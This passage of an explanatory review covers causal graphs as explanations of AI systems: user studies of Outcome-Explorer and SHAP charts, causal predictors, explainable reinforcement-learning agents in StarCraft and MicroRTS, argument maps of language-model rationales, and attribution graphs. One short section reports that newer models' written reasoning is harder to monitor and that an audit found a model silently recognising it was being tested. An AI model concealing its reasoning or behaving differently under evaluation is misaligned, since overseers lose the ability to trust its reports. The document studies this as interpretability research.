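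The results may also not generalize far, because the participants were young and comfortable with web technology, and the researchers limited the graphs to about seven variables.

However, the linear model was an easy case for SHAP. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) describes experiments with neural networks in which SHAP was close to random guessing at identifying which input changes would alter the result, a task much like the one in this study. A graph with linear equations could not reproduce such a network's predictions either, so it would lose the advantage of being the model it explains.

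Mueller's later work uses the two kinds of display together. *XplainAct* (Zhang, Hegde and Mueller, 2025) puts LIME and SHAP charts next to simulated interventions on US counties. In one scenario, an invented resident of Boone County, West Virginia, asks why so many people there die from opioids. The SHAP chart lists poor sleep and mentally unhealthy days among the main contributors. In the simulation, better sleep reduces the number of mentally unhealthy days, which in turn lowers the death rate. The scenarios illustrate how the charts and simulations might be used together, but they do not test whether people understand more with both.

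### The choice of SHAP chart

The same SHAP scores can appear in different charts. Hoque and Mueller used a force plot for individual predictions, a single horizontal bar in which red segments show inputs that raise the prediction and blue segments show inputs that lower it. A waterfall plot gives each input its own row and steps from the base value to the prediction. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of chart matters.

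The researchers showed 438 people seven decisions by a program that approved or refused loans using age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. The program was biased, approving 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set. Each participant saw one of six kinds of chart. The researchers kept the inputs' order of importance and contributions the same in every chart, so that the charts would differ mainly in design.

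The comprehension questions asked what the program would decide, which input mattered most and which inputs pushed the decision in a given direction. Other questions asked about bias and trust. Higher scores mean more of each:

| Chart | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME bar chart | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
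| ELI5, a table with coloured rows | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles, which show how the output changes with one input | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors, which give if-then rules | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The two SHAP charts led to similar comprehension, but average trust was about six points lower with the force plot. Chart type had a significant effect on trust overall, but that doesn't establish a difference between any particular two charts. Still, a study that compares a new display with SHAP may get a different result for trust depending on which SHAP chart it uses. The causal graph did not outperform the force plot on trust, even though the force plot had the lowest trust score of all six charts and so may have been easy to outperform.

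People who understood the biased program better tended to trust it less. Kaufman and colleagues' analysis suggests that this was mostly because they noticed the bias. The researchers then ran three controlled experiments with another 380 people:

- **Adding numbers:** people who could see each input's contribution when they moved the mouse over a ceteris-paribus profile understood the program better (d = 0.68). They also perceived more bias and trusted the program less.
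- **Making the program fairer:** with the same type of chart, people perceived less bias in a fairer program and trusted it more (d = 0.44).
- **Changing only the design:** compared with a simplified chart, one with extra profiles made people perceive less bias and trust the program slightly more (d = 0.20), even though the program was equally biased. Comprehension hardly changed.

The first experiment is the most relevant to Outcome-Explorer because it shows that a display can improve a lot without any causal content. Simply printing the numbers produced a standardised effect as large as the one the graph had on useless changes. The two studies measured different things, so the match is a coincidence.

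The third experiment suggests that trust is a risky goal, because a designer could raise it by making a program's faults harder to see. The unchanged trust in Outcome-Explorer therefore doesn't count against the graph. Hoque and Mueller attribute the lack of change to participants' bad experiences with automated systems. But the same model made the predictions in both conditions, so people had little reason to trust one more than the other.

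Ceteris-paribus profiles might have been a tougher baseline for the graph than either SHAP chart, because they show a flat line for an input that can't change the result, which is what participants needed to know. The profiles did badly in Kaufman and colleagues' comprehension test, but many of the questions were about the importance of each input, which the researchers acknowledge the profiles were not designed to show. Participants who wanted to lower a house price would have needed to know how changing an input would change the price, which the profiles do show.

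Participants in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), an expert focus study on explanations under European data protection law, had a similar complaint about SHAP's presentation. They found the plot confusing, and one preferred written text. Some of Outcome-Explorer's advantage in people's ratings could come from a clearer or more enjoyable design. Participants in Hoque and Mueller's study praised the graph's look, but enjoyment ratings for the two displays did not differ significantly.

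### What a causal predictor may cost in accuracy

A graph that makes the predictions describes them faithfully, but this doesn't help an applicant much if the predictions are poor. Hoque and Mueller acknowledge that causal models might be less accurate than complex ones, and leave the comparison to future experiments. They argue that interpretable models often do worse only because their builders put too little work into preparing the inputs.

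The Outcome-Explorer paper also cites cases in which causal or linear models did better. One of the cited papers, *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* (2019), gives the main theoretical reason to expect this. A model that predicts an illness from its symptoms will make errors when a drug suppresses those symptoms. A model that uses only the illness's causes will keep working, provided that the data include all the causes and that these still produce the illness in the same way.

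But a model that ignores symptoms loses information. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) compared models that used every available feature with models restricted to likely causes of the outcome, across 16 tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. In the diabetes task, the restricted model could use education and past smoking but not high blood pressure or heart disease, which are useful signs of diabetes because they are consequences of it. In all 16 tasks, the models with every feature were more accurate, both on groups like those in the training data and on new ones.

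Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that these datasets did not meet the conditions under which causal models should win. In the three datasets they examined, many supposed causes had an unstable relation to the outcome, perhaps because of hidden confounders or wrong labels, while many other features had a stable one. They simulated data with

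y = ax + s(b · r) + noise

where x is a cause of y, r is a list of non-causal features and s is 1 during training. When s stayed at 1 in the test, the model with every feature won. When s changed to −1, which reversed the relation between r and y, the model that used only x won.

Both sides can therefore be right, and the choice depends on how much the world is likely to change. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) add that a few labelled cases from the new setting can help choose between models. They prove that this works for linear regression if the models' errors differ enough, given the number of cases available. Large changes in the world tend to produce such differences, so causal knowledge is most useful when the new setting is very different from the old one. If a bank's applicants next year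 will resemble this year's, leaving out useful signs may only lead to more wrong decisions.

The linear equations are another possible source of errors, but an interpretable model doesn't have to use them. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. The best at predicting quantities, such as house prices, were explainable boosting machines, which add up a flexible curve for each input, and symbolic regression, which searches for a suitable formula. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

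These results support Hoque and Mueller's general case for interpretable predictors, but not the particular combination of linear equations and direct causes. Additive models can use symptoms as well as causes, and they don't need a causal graph. But they don't show how one input affects another, which was the reason for drawing the graph.

In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) aim to keep the causal graph without losing accuracy. A neural network reads the raw input, such as an image, and a causal graph of recognisable concepts then produces the prediction. The model computes each concept as a weighted sum of its causes, but another network sets the weights separately for each case, so the model can also represent non-linear effects. The researchers report accuracy similar to that of opaque networks.

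The flexible weights would make a display like Outcome-Explorer's harder to use. Its arrows have the same thickness for every house, so what Emily learns about property tax in one neighbourhood also holds in the next. If the weights changed from case to case, the arrows would have to change too, and she could no longer assume that what she learned in one neighbourhood applied in another.

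## Game-playing agents: from action influence models to CausalXRL

Outcome-Explorer predicts the price of one house at a time, but a program that plays a strategy game may take thousands of actions in a row, many of which bring a benefit only much later. Such programs, called agents, usually use reinforcement learning, in which they try out actions and receive rewards for some of the results. Over many games, an agent develops a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation to collect as much reward as possible.

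Heat maps suit these agents poorly. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) point out in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* that these maps are weak at showing how events depend on earlier ones. In StarCraft II, for example, a player needs supply depots to support a larger army, but a map that highlighted the workers building a depot would not show what the depot was for.

### Arrows with actions on them

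*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) proposed the action influence model, a structural causal model in which each arrow applies only when the agent takes a particular action. Each variable has a separate equation for every action that can change it, instead of a single equation.

Their main example is a simplified version of StarCraft II in which the agent builds a base, trains an army and attacks an opponent. The graph has nine variables and four actions. Building barracks has an arrow into the number of barracks, and the other three actions work like this:

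| Action | Causes | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build a supply depot | Workers | Supply depots |
| Train an offensive unit | Supply depots, barracks | Own units |
| Attack | Own units, their health and location, the enemy's location | Destroyed enemy units, destroyed enemy buildings |

The equation for training has the form

own units = F(supply depots, barracks)

and says nothing about what happens to the army during an attack, which has equations of its own.

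The researchers drew the arrows themselves. The program then learned the equations by regression from records of the agent's play. Each record contained a situation, an action, the reward and the next situation. A record of the agent building a supply depot updated only the equation for that action.

### Deriving two answers

Suppose the agent has 12 workers, one supply depot, two barracks and 22 units, and has destroyed ten enemy units and seven buildings. It now builds another supply depot. To answer the question "Why build a supply depot?", the program takes three steps:

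1. It finds the arrow for that action and takes the variable at its head, the number of supply depots.
2. It follows the arrows from there to the end of the graph: supply depots → own units → destroyed units and destroyed buildings. The last two bring the reward, so they serve as the agent's goal.
3. If the chain is long, it keeps only the beginning, the end and the variables just before the end. This chain is too short to lose anything.

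The answer is that more supply depots allow a larger army, which can destroy more of the enemy's units and buildings.

To answer "Why not build barracks?", the program also needs the chain for the action the agent did not take (barracks → own units → destroyed units and destroyed buildings). It then compares the real situation with an imagined one in which building barracks would have been the right choice. In the published example, the only difference is that the imagined situation has three supply depots instead of one. From this difference, the program generates the explanation that building a supply depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more supply depots, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

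That sentence leaves out the numbers one and three, which are the most useful part. With them, a reader could guess that the agent will build barracks once it has enough depots. How the program arrives at three is also unclear, because under the paper's definition it simulates only the variables that come after barracks in the graph, and these don't include supply depots.

Madumal and colleagues tested by computer whether the learned equations could predict the agent's next action. Linear equations predicted it correctly 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, but only 56.9% of the time for a simulated two-legged walker, whose actions vary continuously.

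### What 120 people learned from the answers

The researchers then recruited 120 people online and split them evenly into four groups. One group saw only video of the agent playing. Another got explanations that named a relevant variable, such as "this action is likely to increase that variable". A third got the causal explanations, and the last got a more detailed version whose graph broke actions into smaller ones.

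Participants watched five 15-second clips. After each one, they could ask as many questions as they liked about why the agent had or had not taken an action. Those in the causal groups saw a written answer and a picture of the relevant part of the graph. The relevant-variable explanations also came with a graph, which linked situations and actions.

Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. A correct answer earned two points, "I don't know" earned one, and a wrong answer earned none, so someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8 out of 16.

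| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Video only | 8.53 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| Causal explanations | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal explanations | 10.20 |

People given causal explanations did significantly better than those given only the video (p = 0.006) and those given relevant-variable explanations (p = 0.034). If "I don't know" counts as wrong, people with causal explanations got about 5.5 of the eight predictions right, compared with 4.2 for those with only the video. The detailed version did not differ significantly from any of the others.

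This is better evidence than most of the earlier cases offer, because the study was fairly large and measured what people could predict. In the more informative comparison, with relevant variables, both groups saw a graph, so the advantage probably came from the content of the explanations, such as the chain from an action to its goal. But no group got the written answers without the graph, so we can't tell whether the graph itself helped.

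The test also covered only the agent's next step. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, note that people may be able to guess an agent's next action, and that even a correct prediction reveals little about a plan that takes hundreds of actions. They suggest also asking people what the agent is trying to achieve overall, or over the next few moves. However, half of the StarCraft clips required participants to combine chains they had seen separately, and participants did only slightly worse on these clips.

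People rated the causal explanations as significantly more complete, satisfying and sufficient in detail than the relevant-variable ones. Their ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly, but their predictions did. Several earlier studies found the opposite, with ratings rising without any gain in performance.

Participants rated whether the agent was predictable, reliable and safe, and whether they felt confident in it. None of these four trust ratings differed significantly between groups. Yet the abstract of the version that Madumal and colleagues published in 2020 lists trust as one of three measures and reports that causal explanations did better on "these measures". In the results section, the researchers suggest that trust may take more interaction to develop, or that their agent may not be a trustworthy player. If it wasn't, understanding it well gave people no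 reason to trust it more.

### "A enables B and B causes C"

An action influence model describes the game, so its answers give reasons an action would be a good idea, but the agent may have chosen it for other reasons. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the same four researchers tried to make the explanations reflect the agent's choices more closely.

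The researchers first collected 240 explanations of the agent's behaviour from 30 people, who often mentioned something the agent would do later. One wrote that the AI would want barracks so that it could then train soldiers. The researchers call the later action, here training soldiers, the distal action. Psychologists call this kind of sequence an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, a storm leaves water on the road, which lets ice form, and the ice causes an accident the next day.

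Their new model has three parts. A small decision tree imitates the agent's policy and supplies the conditions under which the agent takes an action. The causal graph removes conditions that have no causal connection with the action and supplies the goal. A neural network, trained on sequences of play, predicts which later action the current one will enable.

Suppose the agent trains a marine, a basic soldier, instead of building barracks. The older explanation is that training a marine gives the agent more units, which helps it reach its goal of destroying the enemy's units and buildings. The distal explanation adds that the agent has fewer than the optimal 18 units and that training a marine will allow it to attack.

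The researchers tested both kinds of explanation on 90 people in three scenarios built with StarCraft II. In one, the agent fought an enemy. In another, it rescued a missing unit by air. In the third, the agent and the participant put up a series of buildings together, and participants had to choose their own next action rather than predict the agent's. Each person saw all three scenarios, each with a different kind of explanation, and answered four questions about each. These are the shares of correct answers:

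| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations did significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but significantly better than the older causal explanations only in the scenario where people built together with the agent. Ratings followed the same pattern. In the building scenario, for example, 42% of the ratings for understanding were the maximum of 5 with distal explanations, compared with 19% with causal ones.

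The older explanations did less well than in the first study. The paper reports two tests. One treats every answer as independent, although each person gave four. The other compares people's scores, which is safer, and it found no significant advantage of causal explanations over no explanation in any of the three scenarios, although average scores were higher with causal explanations in each. With 30 people in each cell, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

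The large gain in the building task makes sense, because each building made the next one possible, and distal explanations name the next step. But these explanations also give a number, such as the 18 units, and use a decision tree instead of equations for the game. The study can't show which of these changes helped, and the researchers say they need further experiments to find out why the collaborative task was different.

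### Learning the graph from play

The researchers drew the graphs for both studies by hand. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies this as the shortcoming of the distal model. Drawing a graph by hand may not be feasible for a larger game, and the graph can also contain relations that the agent never learned to use.

Yu and colleagues learned the graph from records of play instead. Their algorithm tests whether the current value of each variable or action helps to predict the next value of another variable, given everything else. The arrows can only point forward in time. A neural network then estimates which arrows matter under each action. In a simulated environment with known causes and deliberately misleading correlations, this method identified 99.3% of the dependencies correctly, compared with 90.0% for the neural network without the tests.

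One of their agents had to produce as many marines as possible within 15 minutes. Its graph correctly showed that marines need barracks, supply depots and money. But it had no arrow from the number of workers to the amount of money, although experienced players know that more workers bring in more income. The agent had rarely tried building more workers, so the records contained too little evidence of their effect. The missing arrow could help a developer see what the agent failed to explore, but the graph would mislead a beginner trying to learn the game from it.

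### CausalXRL: an estimate for every pair

In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) return to arrows without actions. They argue that in a game with many units, arrows labelled with actions mostly restate the rules. Anyone watching the game can already see, for example, that attacking units destroy the enemy's base. Mueller also worked on Outcome-Explorer, but the graph in *CausalXRL* explains a separate neural network instead of replacing it.

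Their main example is MicroRTS, a small strategy game for research. Two players, blue and red, gather resources, build barracks, produce units and fight on a 16-by-16 grid. The game state has 27 values for each square, or 6,912 in all, which is far too many for a graph. So experts choose the features, which are mostly counts, such as the number of blue barracks or red workers. In an appendix, the researchers propose that experts suggest features separately, argue about disputed ones while looking at the same scenes, and then vote.

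CausalXRL replays many games and records the features whenever they change. For each ordered pair of features, it then fits a model called BART (Bayesian additive regression trees), which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees and also estimates how uncertain the result is. The model predicts the next change in feature i from feature j and all the others. The effect of j on i is

effect = f(j = 1, other features) − f(j = 0, other features)

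where f is the model's prediction. For a count, 0 stands for its average over the recorded games and 1 for one standard deviation above it. The model produces many estimates of this difference, and CausalXRL draws an arrow if the middle 95% of them are all above zero or all below it.

In a smaller version of the game with 14 features, this method built the graph in 0.5 seconds, compared with 20.9 for the PC algorithm and 7.4 for FCI. But unlike FCI, it assumes that the features include every common cause. Two counts may seem related just because both grow in the later stages of the game, so the researchers also include the time elapsed. The counts still leave out the units' positions, which affect who can attack whom.

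The program makes two kinds of graph. A global graph summarises all the recorded games and has no numbers on its arrows. It can omit an effect that is positive in some situations and negative in others, because the estimates then fall on both sides of zero. A local graph applies the same models to one moment of one game, and gives each arrow a strength and a sign. Its arrows change as the game goes on, so a reader can't assume that an earlier graph still applies.

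### From barracks to enemy Heavies

In one of the paper's examples, a blue worker is building barracks while red already has barracks and is producing a Heavy. A Heavy can take four points of damage and deals four, but only to a neighbouring square. A Ranged unit can take one point and deals one, from up to three squares away. A Heavy would therefore destroy a Ranged unit in one blow, but the Ranged unit can start shooting before the Heavy reaches it.

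The local graph contains the chain

blue barracks → blue Ranged units → red Heavies

with a positive first arrow and a negative second one. More barracks should mean more Ranged units, which should mean fewer red Heavies. In the game, the agent finished the barracks and produced a Ranged unit, which destroyed a red Heavy.

The graph also has a negative arrow from blue Heavies to red Heavies, so producing blue Heavies should also reduce the number of red ones. When the researchers simulated this, a blue Heavy destroyed a red one. Both outcomes fit the graph, but they are single events in a game where units destroy each other all the time, so they are weak evidence that the arrows are right.

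Negative arrows run in both directions between blue Heavies and blue Ranged units. Most causal graphs don't allow such loops, but this one can because every arrow runs from a count at one moment to a change at the next. The loop represents a trade-off in production, since each unit costs two resources and an agent that spends them on one type can't spend them on the other. The arrow from Ranged units to Heavies is stronger, at −0.88 compared with −0.55 for the reverse.

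These arrows depend on the game's rules, the agent's habits and the opponent. The rules let barracks produce three types of unit, so the arrow from barracks to Ranged units partly reflects what this agent tends to build. The arrow from Ranged units to red Heavies depends on how both sides fight. The opponent was always the same program, the winner of a 2020 competition, and a different opponent might have produced a different graph.

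Missing arrows also need careful interpretation, since an arrow may be missing only because the recorded games did not show a clear enough effect. When Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold for the global graph from 90% to 95%, five arrows disappeared, including the one from red barracks to red Heavies, even though barracks produce Heavies. At 99%, both arrows of the loop between blue Heavies and blue Ranged units disappeared too.

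### Predicting the agent's actions

To test whether the local graphs reflect what agents do, the researchers added the agent's action as a node and used the features with arrows into it to predict the action. Stronger arrows counted for more. The table compares the accuracy with that of a linear model and a decision tree that used the features directly:

| Environment | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
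|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel (two-player Pong) | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

CausalXRL did best in every environment except the simplest one. The 86.0% for MicroRTS-Lite is a good result, but it is limited evidence about the graphs for three reasons. The test left out situations where the graph offered no explanation because no arrow led into the action. The predictions also used features that the graph did not show as causes, which a person reading the graph would not have. And BART combines many trees, so it may well beat a single decision tree without any causal graph. A comparison with BART alone would have shown how much the graph contributed.

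### Eight experts try the graphs

Zhang and colleagues also tested the system on eight people with at least seven years' experience of strategy games. After learning the rules of MicroRTS and the basics of causality, the participants watched a game, wrote down the causal relations they noticed and compared them with the global graph. One participant said that discovering such strategies would normally take a lot of time and observation.

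The participants then predicted what would happen a few steps after a given situation. Each person did this under two conditions, with different questions in each. All eight answers were correct with the local graphs, compared with four of eight with SHAP values and the chance to look back at earlier situations.

People who had the graph could not look back at earlier situations, so the two conditions differed in more than the graph. According to the paper's appendix, the comparison group had only the current and earlier situations, so it is unclear how much SHAP mattered. The numbers are also small. If each person answered one question per condition, as the totals suggest, four people did better with the graph and none did worse. If the displays were equally good, all four differences would still be in the same direction one time in eight.

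The questions suited the graph too. One asked how the agent would respond to an enemy that was building Heavies, and the options included "Build a Barrack → Build more Ranged(s)", which looks like a path in the graph. Another asked which type of blue unit would change first if red had more Heavies. Someone could answer both by following arrows, without knowing why the agent plays as it does. That skill would still help a person anticipate the agent's moves, but it is narrower than understanding its strategy. The researchers call the evidence exploratory and say they did not design the study for statistical comparisons.

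The experts gave the local graphs average ratings of 4.63 out of 5 for understanding, 4.50 for satisfaction and 4.38 for sufficient information. The global graph got 4.50, 4.00 and 3.75, and one expert wanted it to show whether effects were positive or negative. The three trust ratings for the local graphs ranged from 4.00 to 4.75. Nobody rated the SHAP condition on the same questions, so we can't tell from these ratings whether the graphs raised trust.

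One expert at first thought the two negative arrows forming a loop between Heavies and Ranged units were contradictory, as if each unit both prevented and depended on the other. After the experimenter explained the loop, the expert compared the strengths of the arrows and saw the trade-off. Even someone with years of experience in such games may therefore need help reading a graph of one, and a user at home would not have an experimenter to explain it.

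### A graph that imitates the agent

Zhang and colleagues warn that their graphs are surrogates. The graphs should match the agent's behaviour in the recorded games, but they do not recover its reasoning or its neural network's calculations. The network receives the whole grid and may never count Ranged units. The agent might produce one because of where an enemy stands, and the graph would still show an arrow from barracks to Ranged units if the two regularly occurred together. Two agents that played identically would get the same graph, even if their networks worked differently.

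The graph is therefore safest to use as a guide to how the agent plays against familiar opponents. The method does not support reading the chain from barracks to red Heavies as the agent's plan, although the paper encourages experts to read it that way by describing the chain as a promising strategy from the agent's perspective.

Surrogates can also misrepresent an agent's behaviour. Heinrich, Keshavarzi and Arslan (2026), in *Explain Decisions, Not Just Predictions!*, tested several kinds of explanation for reinforcement learning agents and found problems with the faithfulness of causal ones. In their experiments with people, the kinds of explanation that seemed to help people predict an agent differed from those that seemed to help them understand it.

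Researchers can get firmer evidence about what an agent's actions do by interfering with them. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, add a small random shift to each action before the agent carries it out:

executed action = chosen action + random shift

They then measure how the total reward changes, and summarise the results in a causal model with only two nodes: a learned combination of situations and actions, and the reward it affects. As in CAMEL, random interventions guard against hidden common causes. The researchers used the method to find biases and failures in agents that balance a pendulum or play table tennis with a robot arm. The method shows which patterns in an agent's play make it succeed or fail, but not why the network produces those patterns.

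## Language models: graphs of stated reasons and of internal features

Unlike a game-playing agent, a language model can write down reasons for its answers. If someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it might write that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. That explanation is easy to draw as a graph from Dallas through Texas to Austin, where each arrow means that one statement supports another. Researchers who looked inside a language model drew nearly the same graph, but their arrows mean that one part of the network influenced another while the model was producing the word "Austin".

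### Turning a rationale into an argument map

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied graphs of written reasons in *GRAPHIONALE*. They first asked ten daily users of language models at their institution to compare written explanations with simple graphs of the same content. Some said that reading boxes full of sentences was like reading the text again. Others could not tell what the lines meant or thought there were too many boxes on the screen. One suggested three or four layers with three to five boxes in each.

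The resulting program, Graphionale, draws argument maps, which teachers and debaters have long used to lay out a case. It starts from a question and an answer, and GPT-5.4 then does two things:

1. It divides the case for the answer into premises, intermediate conclusions and a final conclusion, and joins them with arrows that stand for support or objection.
2. It shortens each statement to a few words, if possible to two things and the relation between them, such as "5am–6am", "walking toward" and "Statue of Liberty".

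That example comes from a puzzle about when a person could have gone to the park, given what they were doing at other hours. The map collects the known activities, which rule out time slots until one is left. Readers can open and close branches and point at a box to see the full sentence behind it.

The answer is chosen before the map is made. For their tests, the researchers chose the answers and had GPT-5.4 generate arguments for them, whether they were right or wrong. Two people then checked 180 maps, including 60 for wrong answers. Of those 60, 30 contained a wrong conclusion drawn from valid evidence, 26 contained false or invented evidence, and 10 left out a necessary fact. The maps for correct answers had almost none of these faults, so a careful reader had a real chance of telling good advice from bad.

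### An experiment with verbal and visual puzzles

The main experiment had 204 online participants. About half solved verbal puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects or keeping track of them through a series of swaps. The others solved visual puzzles by finding the rules behind a pattern of shapes and choosing the missing piece. For each type of puzzle, one group saw the rationale as a graph and another saw it as text with headings and bullet points.

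Both formats came from the same argument map, and the text contained everything in the full version of the boxes. This makes the comparison fairer than most of the earlier ones, where the graph and the alternative differed in content as well as form. But the graph also had shorter wording and branches that people could collapse, so the arrows may not account for all the differences.

Each person answered 15 questions, ten of them hard. They gave a first answer, read the rationale and could then change their answer. The rationale argued for an answer, which was wrong on five questions, but the display did not recommend one separately. To measure trust, the researchers recorded how often people followed wrong rationales, rejected correct ones, and replaced a wrong answer with the right one.

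The table shows how the results with the graph differed from those with the text:

| Measure | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Following a wrong rationale | 14.4 points lower | No significant difference reported |
| Correcting a wrong rationale | 12.7 points higher | 23.3 points lower |
| Rejecting a correct rationale | No significant difference reported | 18.6 points higher |
| Rated satisfaction | 0.76 lower | 0.74 higher |
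| Rated mental effort | 0.53 higher | 0.94 higher |
| Time per question | No difference | 28.2 seconds instead of 36.7 |

On the verbal puzzles, the graph helped only on the hard questions, where people followed wrong rationales 19.9 points less often with it. It did harm on both the easy and hard visual puzzles.

The paper doesn't report accuracy separately, but a final answer was right if the person accepted a correct rationale or corrected a wrong one, so a rough estimate is possible. On the visual puzzles, accuracy must have been about 20 points lower with the graph. On the verbal puzzles, the extra corrections would add only about 4 points to accuracy, because just a third of the rationales were wrong. The gain would be even smaller with an AI that makes fewer mistakes.

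People's ratings again did not match their performance. Although the graph helped people solve verbal puzzles, they were less satisfied with it and found it less usable. People solving visual puzzles did worse with the graph but found it more engaging and more helpful. Wang and colleagues report no significant difference in self-rated understanding for either type of puzzle. Delarue, Bertrand and Viard (2024), whom they cite, had found a related mismatch in recommender systems, where people considered graphs more usable than lists of feature scores, but text sometimes gave them a better objective understanding.

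The researchers think that the visual puzzles went badly because the graph described shapes in words without pointing to them in the picture, so readers had to keep the picture in mind while working through an abstract diagram. That can't be the full explanation, since the text didn't point to the picture either, and more than a quarter of the people who read the text and commented asked for something that did. The researchers also suggest that the tidy graph may have made people feel they had understood, so they checked less, which would fit the shorter times.

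On the verbal puzzles, the graph may have made some people more suspicious in general. One participant said that after finding a mistake they no longer trusted the AI to give a correct answer. Across both types of puzzle, people who enjoy demanding thinking followed fewer wrong rationales with the graph, but they also rejected more correct ones. On the verbal puzzles, however, people corrected wrong advice more often, and this increase was almost as large as the drop in following it. People can't find the right answer through suspicion alone, so most of the benefit there probably came from finding the faults.

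### Why a stated reason need not be a cause

Finding a fault in an argument is useful, but it is different from understanding the AI. Participants could not have learned from the maps why GPT-5.4 prefers one answer to another, because it had not chosen the answers. Deleting a premise from a map would have weakened the argument without changing the answer. So the arrows do not show what caused the answer, even when every statement in the map is true and every inference is valid.

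Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can influence the answer, because the model processes it as input while writing the rest. But the answer may also depend on something the text leaves out, and the model might have given the same answer without the text. Drawing the written steps as a graph doesn't test whether they influenced the answer. One test is to change a step and see whether the answer changes.

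Recent models give more reason for caution. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites a report from OpenAI that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The reasons these models write may still be true, but the text can leave out more of the reasoning behind an answer.

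In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One describes a snapshot of the model's internal activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. When the researchers used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the internal activity indicated that the model had recognised it was being tested, although its text did not mention this.

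The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly require the descriptions to be true, so the researchers checked the cases with independent methods. If the researchers are right, even a carefully drawn graph of the written reasons would have had no box for the test.

### Building an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for drawing what happens inside a language model as an attribution graph. Each graph covers one prompt and the one token (a word or part of a word) that the model produces next.

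In each of the network's many layers, neurons process the information at every position in the text, and a mechanism called attention moves information between positions. A single neuron often seems to respond to several unrelated things, which makes neurons poor nodes for a graph, so the method starts by replacing them.

**Replacing the neurons.** The researchers train a large set of new units to reproduce the combined output of the neurons in each layer. They call these units features, which here means parts of a network and not inputs such as income. Training minimises

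loss = squared error in reproducing the neurons' output + penalty for active features

The penalty keeps most features inactive at any moment, and the active ones often respond to something people can recognise, such as mentions of Texas. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, the researchers trained 30 million features, and an average of 235 were active per token.

The features don't reproduce the neurons perfectly, so for the prompt under study, the researchers add "error nodes" that supply whatever is missing. They also copy the attention patterns from the original model and hold them fixed. The patched model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

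**Computing the arrows.** With attention fixed, one feature's direct influence on another is a simple product:

arrow from s to t = activity of s × weight from s to t

The input to a feature is the sum of the values on the arrows into it. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 3 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.4. The arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" then has a value of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. If the other arrows into "Texas" add up to 0.5, its input is 1.7, and "Texas" becomes active if 1.7 is above its threshold.

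**Pruning.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. To decide what to keep, the researchers work out how much each node influences the output along every possible path. If the table A lists each node's share of the direct input to every other node, then A² covers paths of two arrows, A³ covers paths of three, and

total influence = A + A² + A³ + …

Removing the nodes with little influence on the output typically eliminates nine in ten nodes, but loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained. No cutoff is obviously right. For one prompt, the default setting kept 55 nodes and gave a completeness score of 0.70, while a looser setting kept 236 nodes and gave a score of 0.87.

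**Grouping and labelling.** A pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes. The researchers read examples of text in which each feature is active, label the feature, and combine features that play the same role into one box. In one example, the model had to complete the acronym of an invented "National Digital Analytics Group". The researchers put three features that responded to the word "digital" in different contexts into one box, because only the word's first letter mattered for the task. They tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method could handle all the cases they needed.

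The graph describes the patched version of the model, so the researchers test it on the original. They suppress or strengthen a group of features and check whether the rest of the network and the output change as the graph predicts.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It might have worked out the state first, or used a link between Dallas and Austin memorised from similar sentences.

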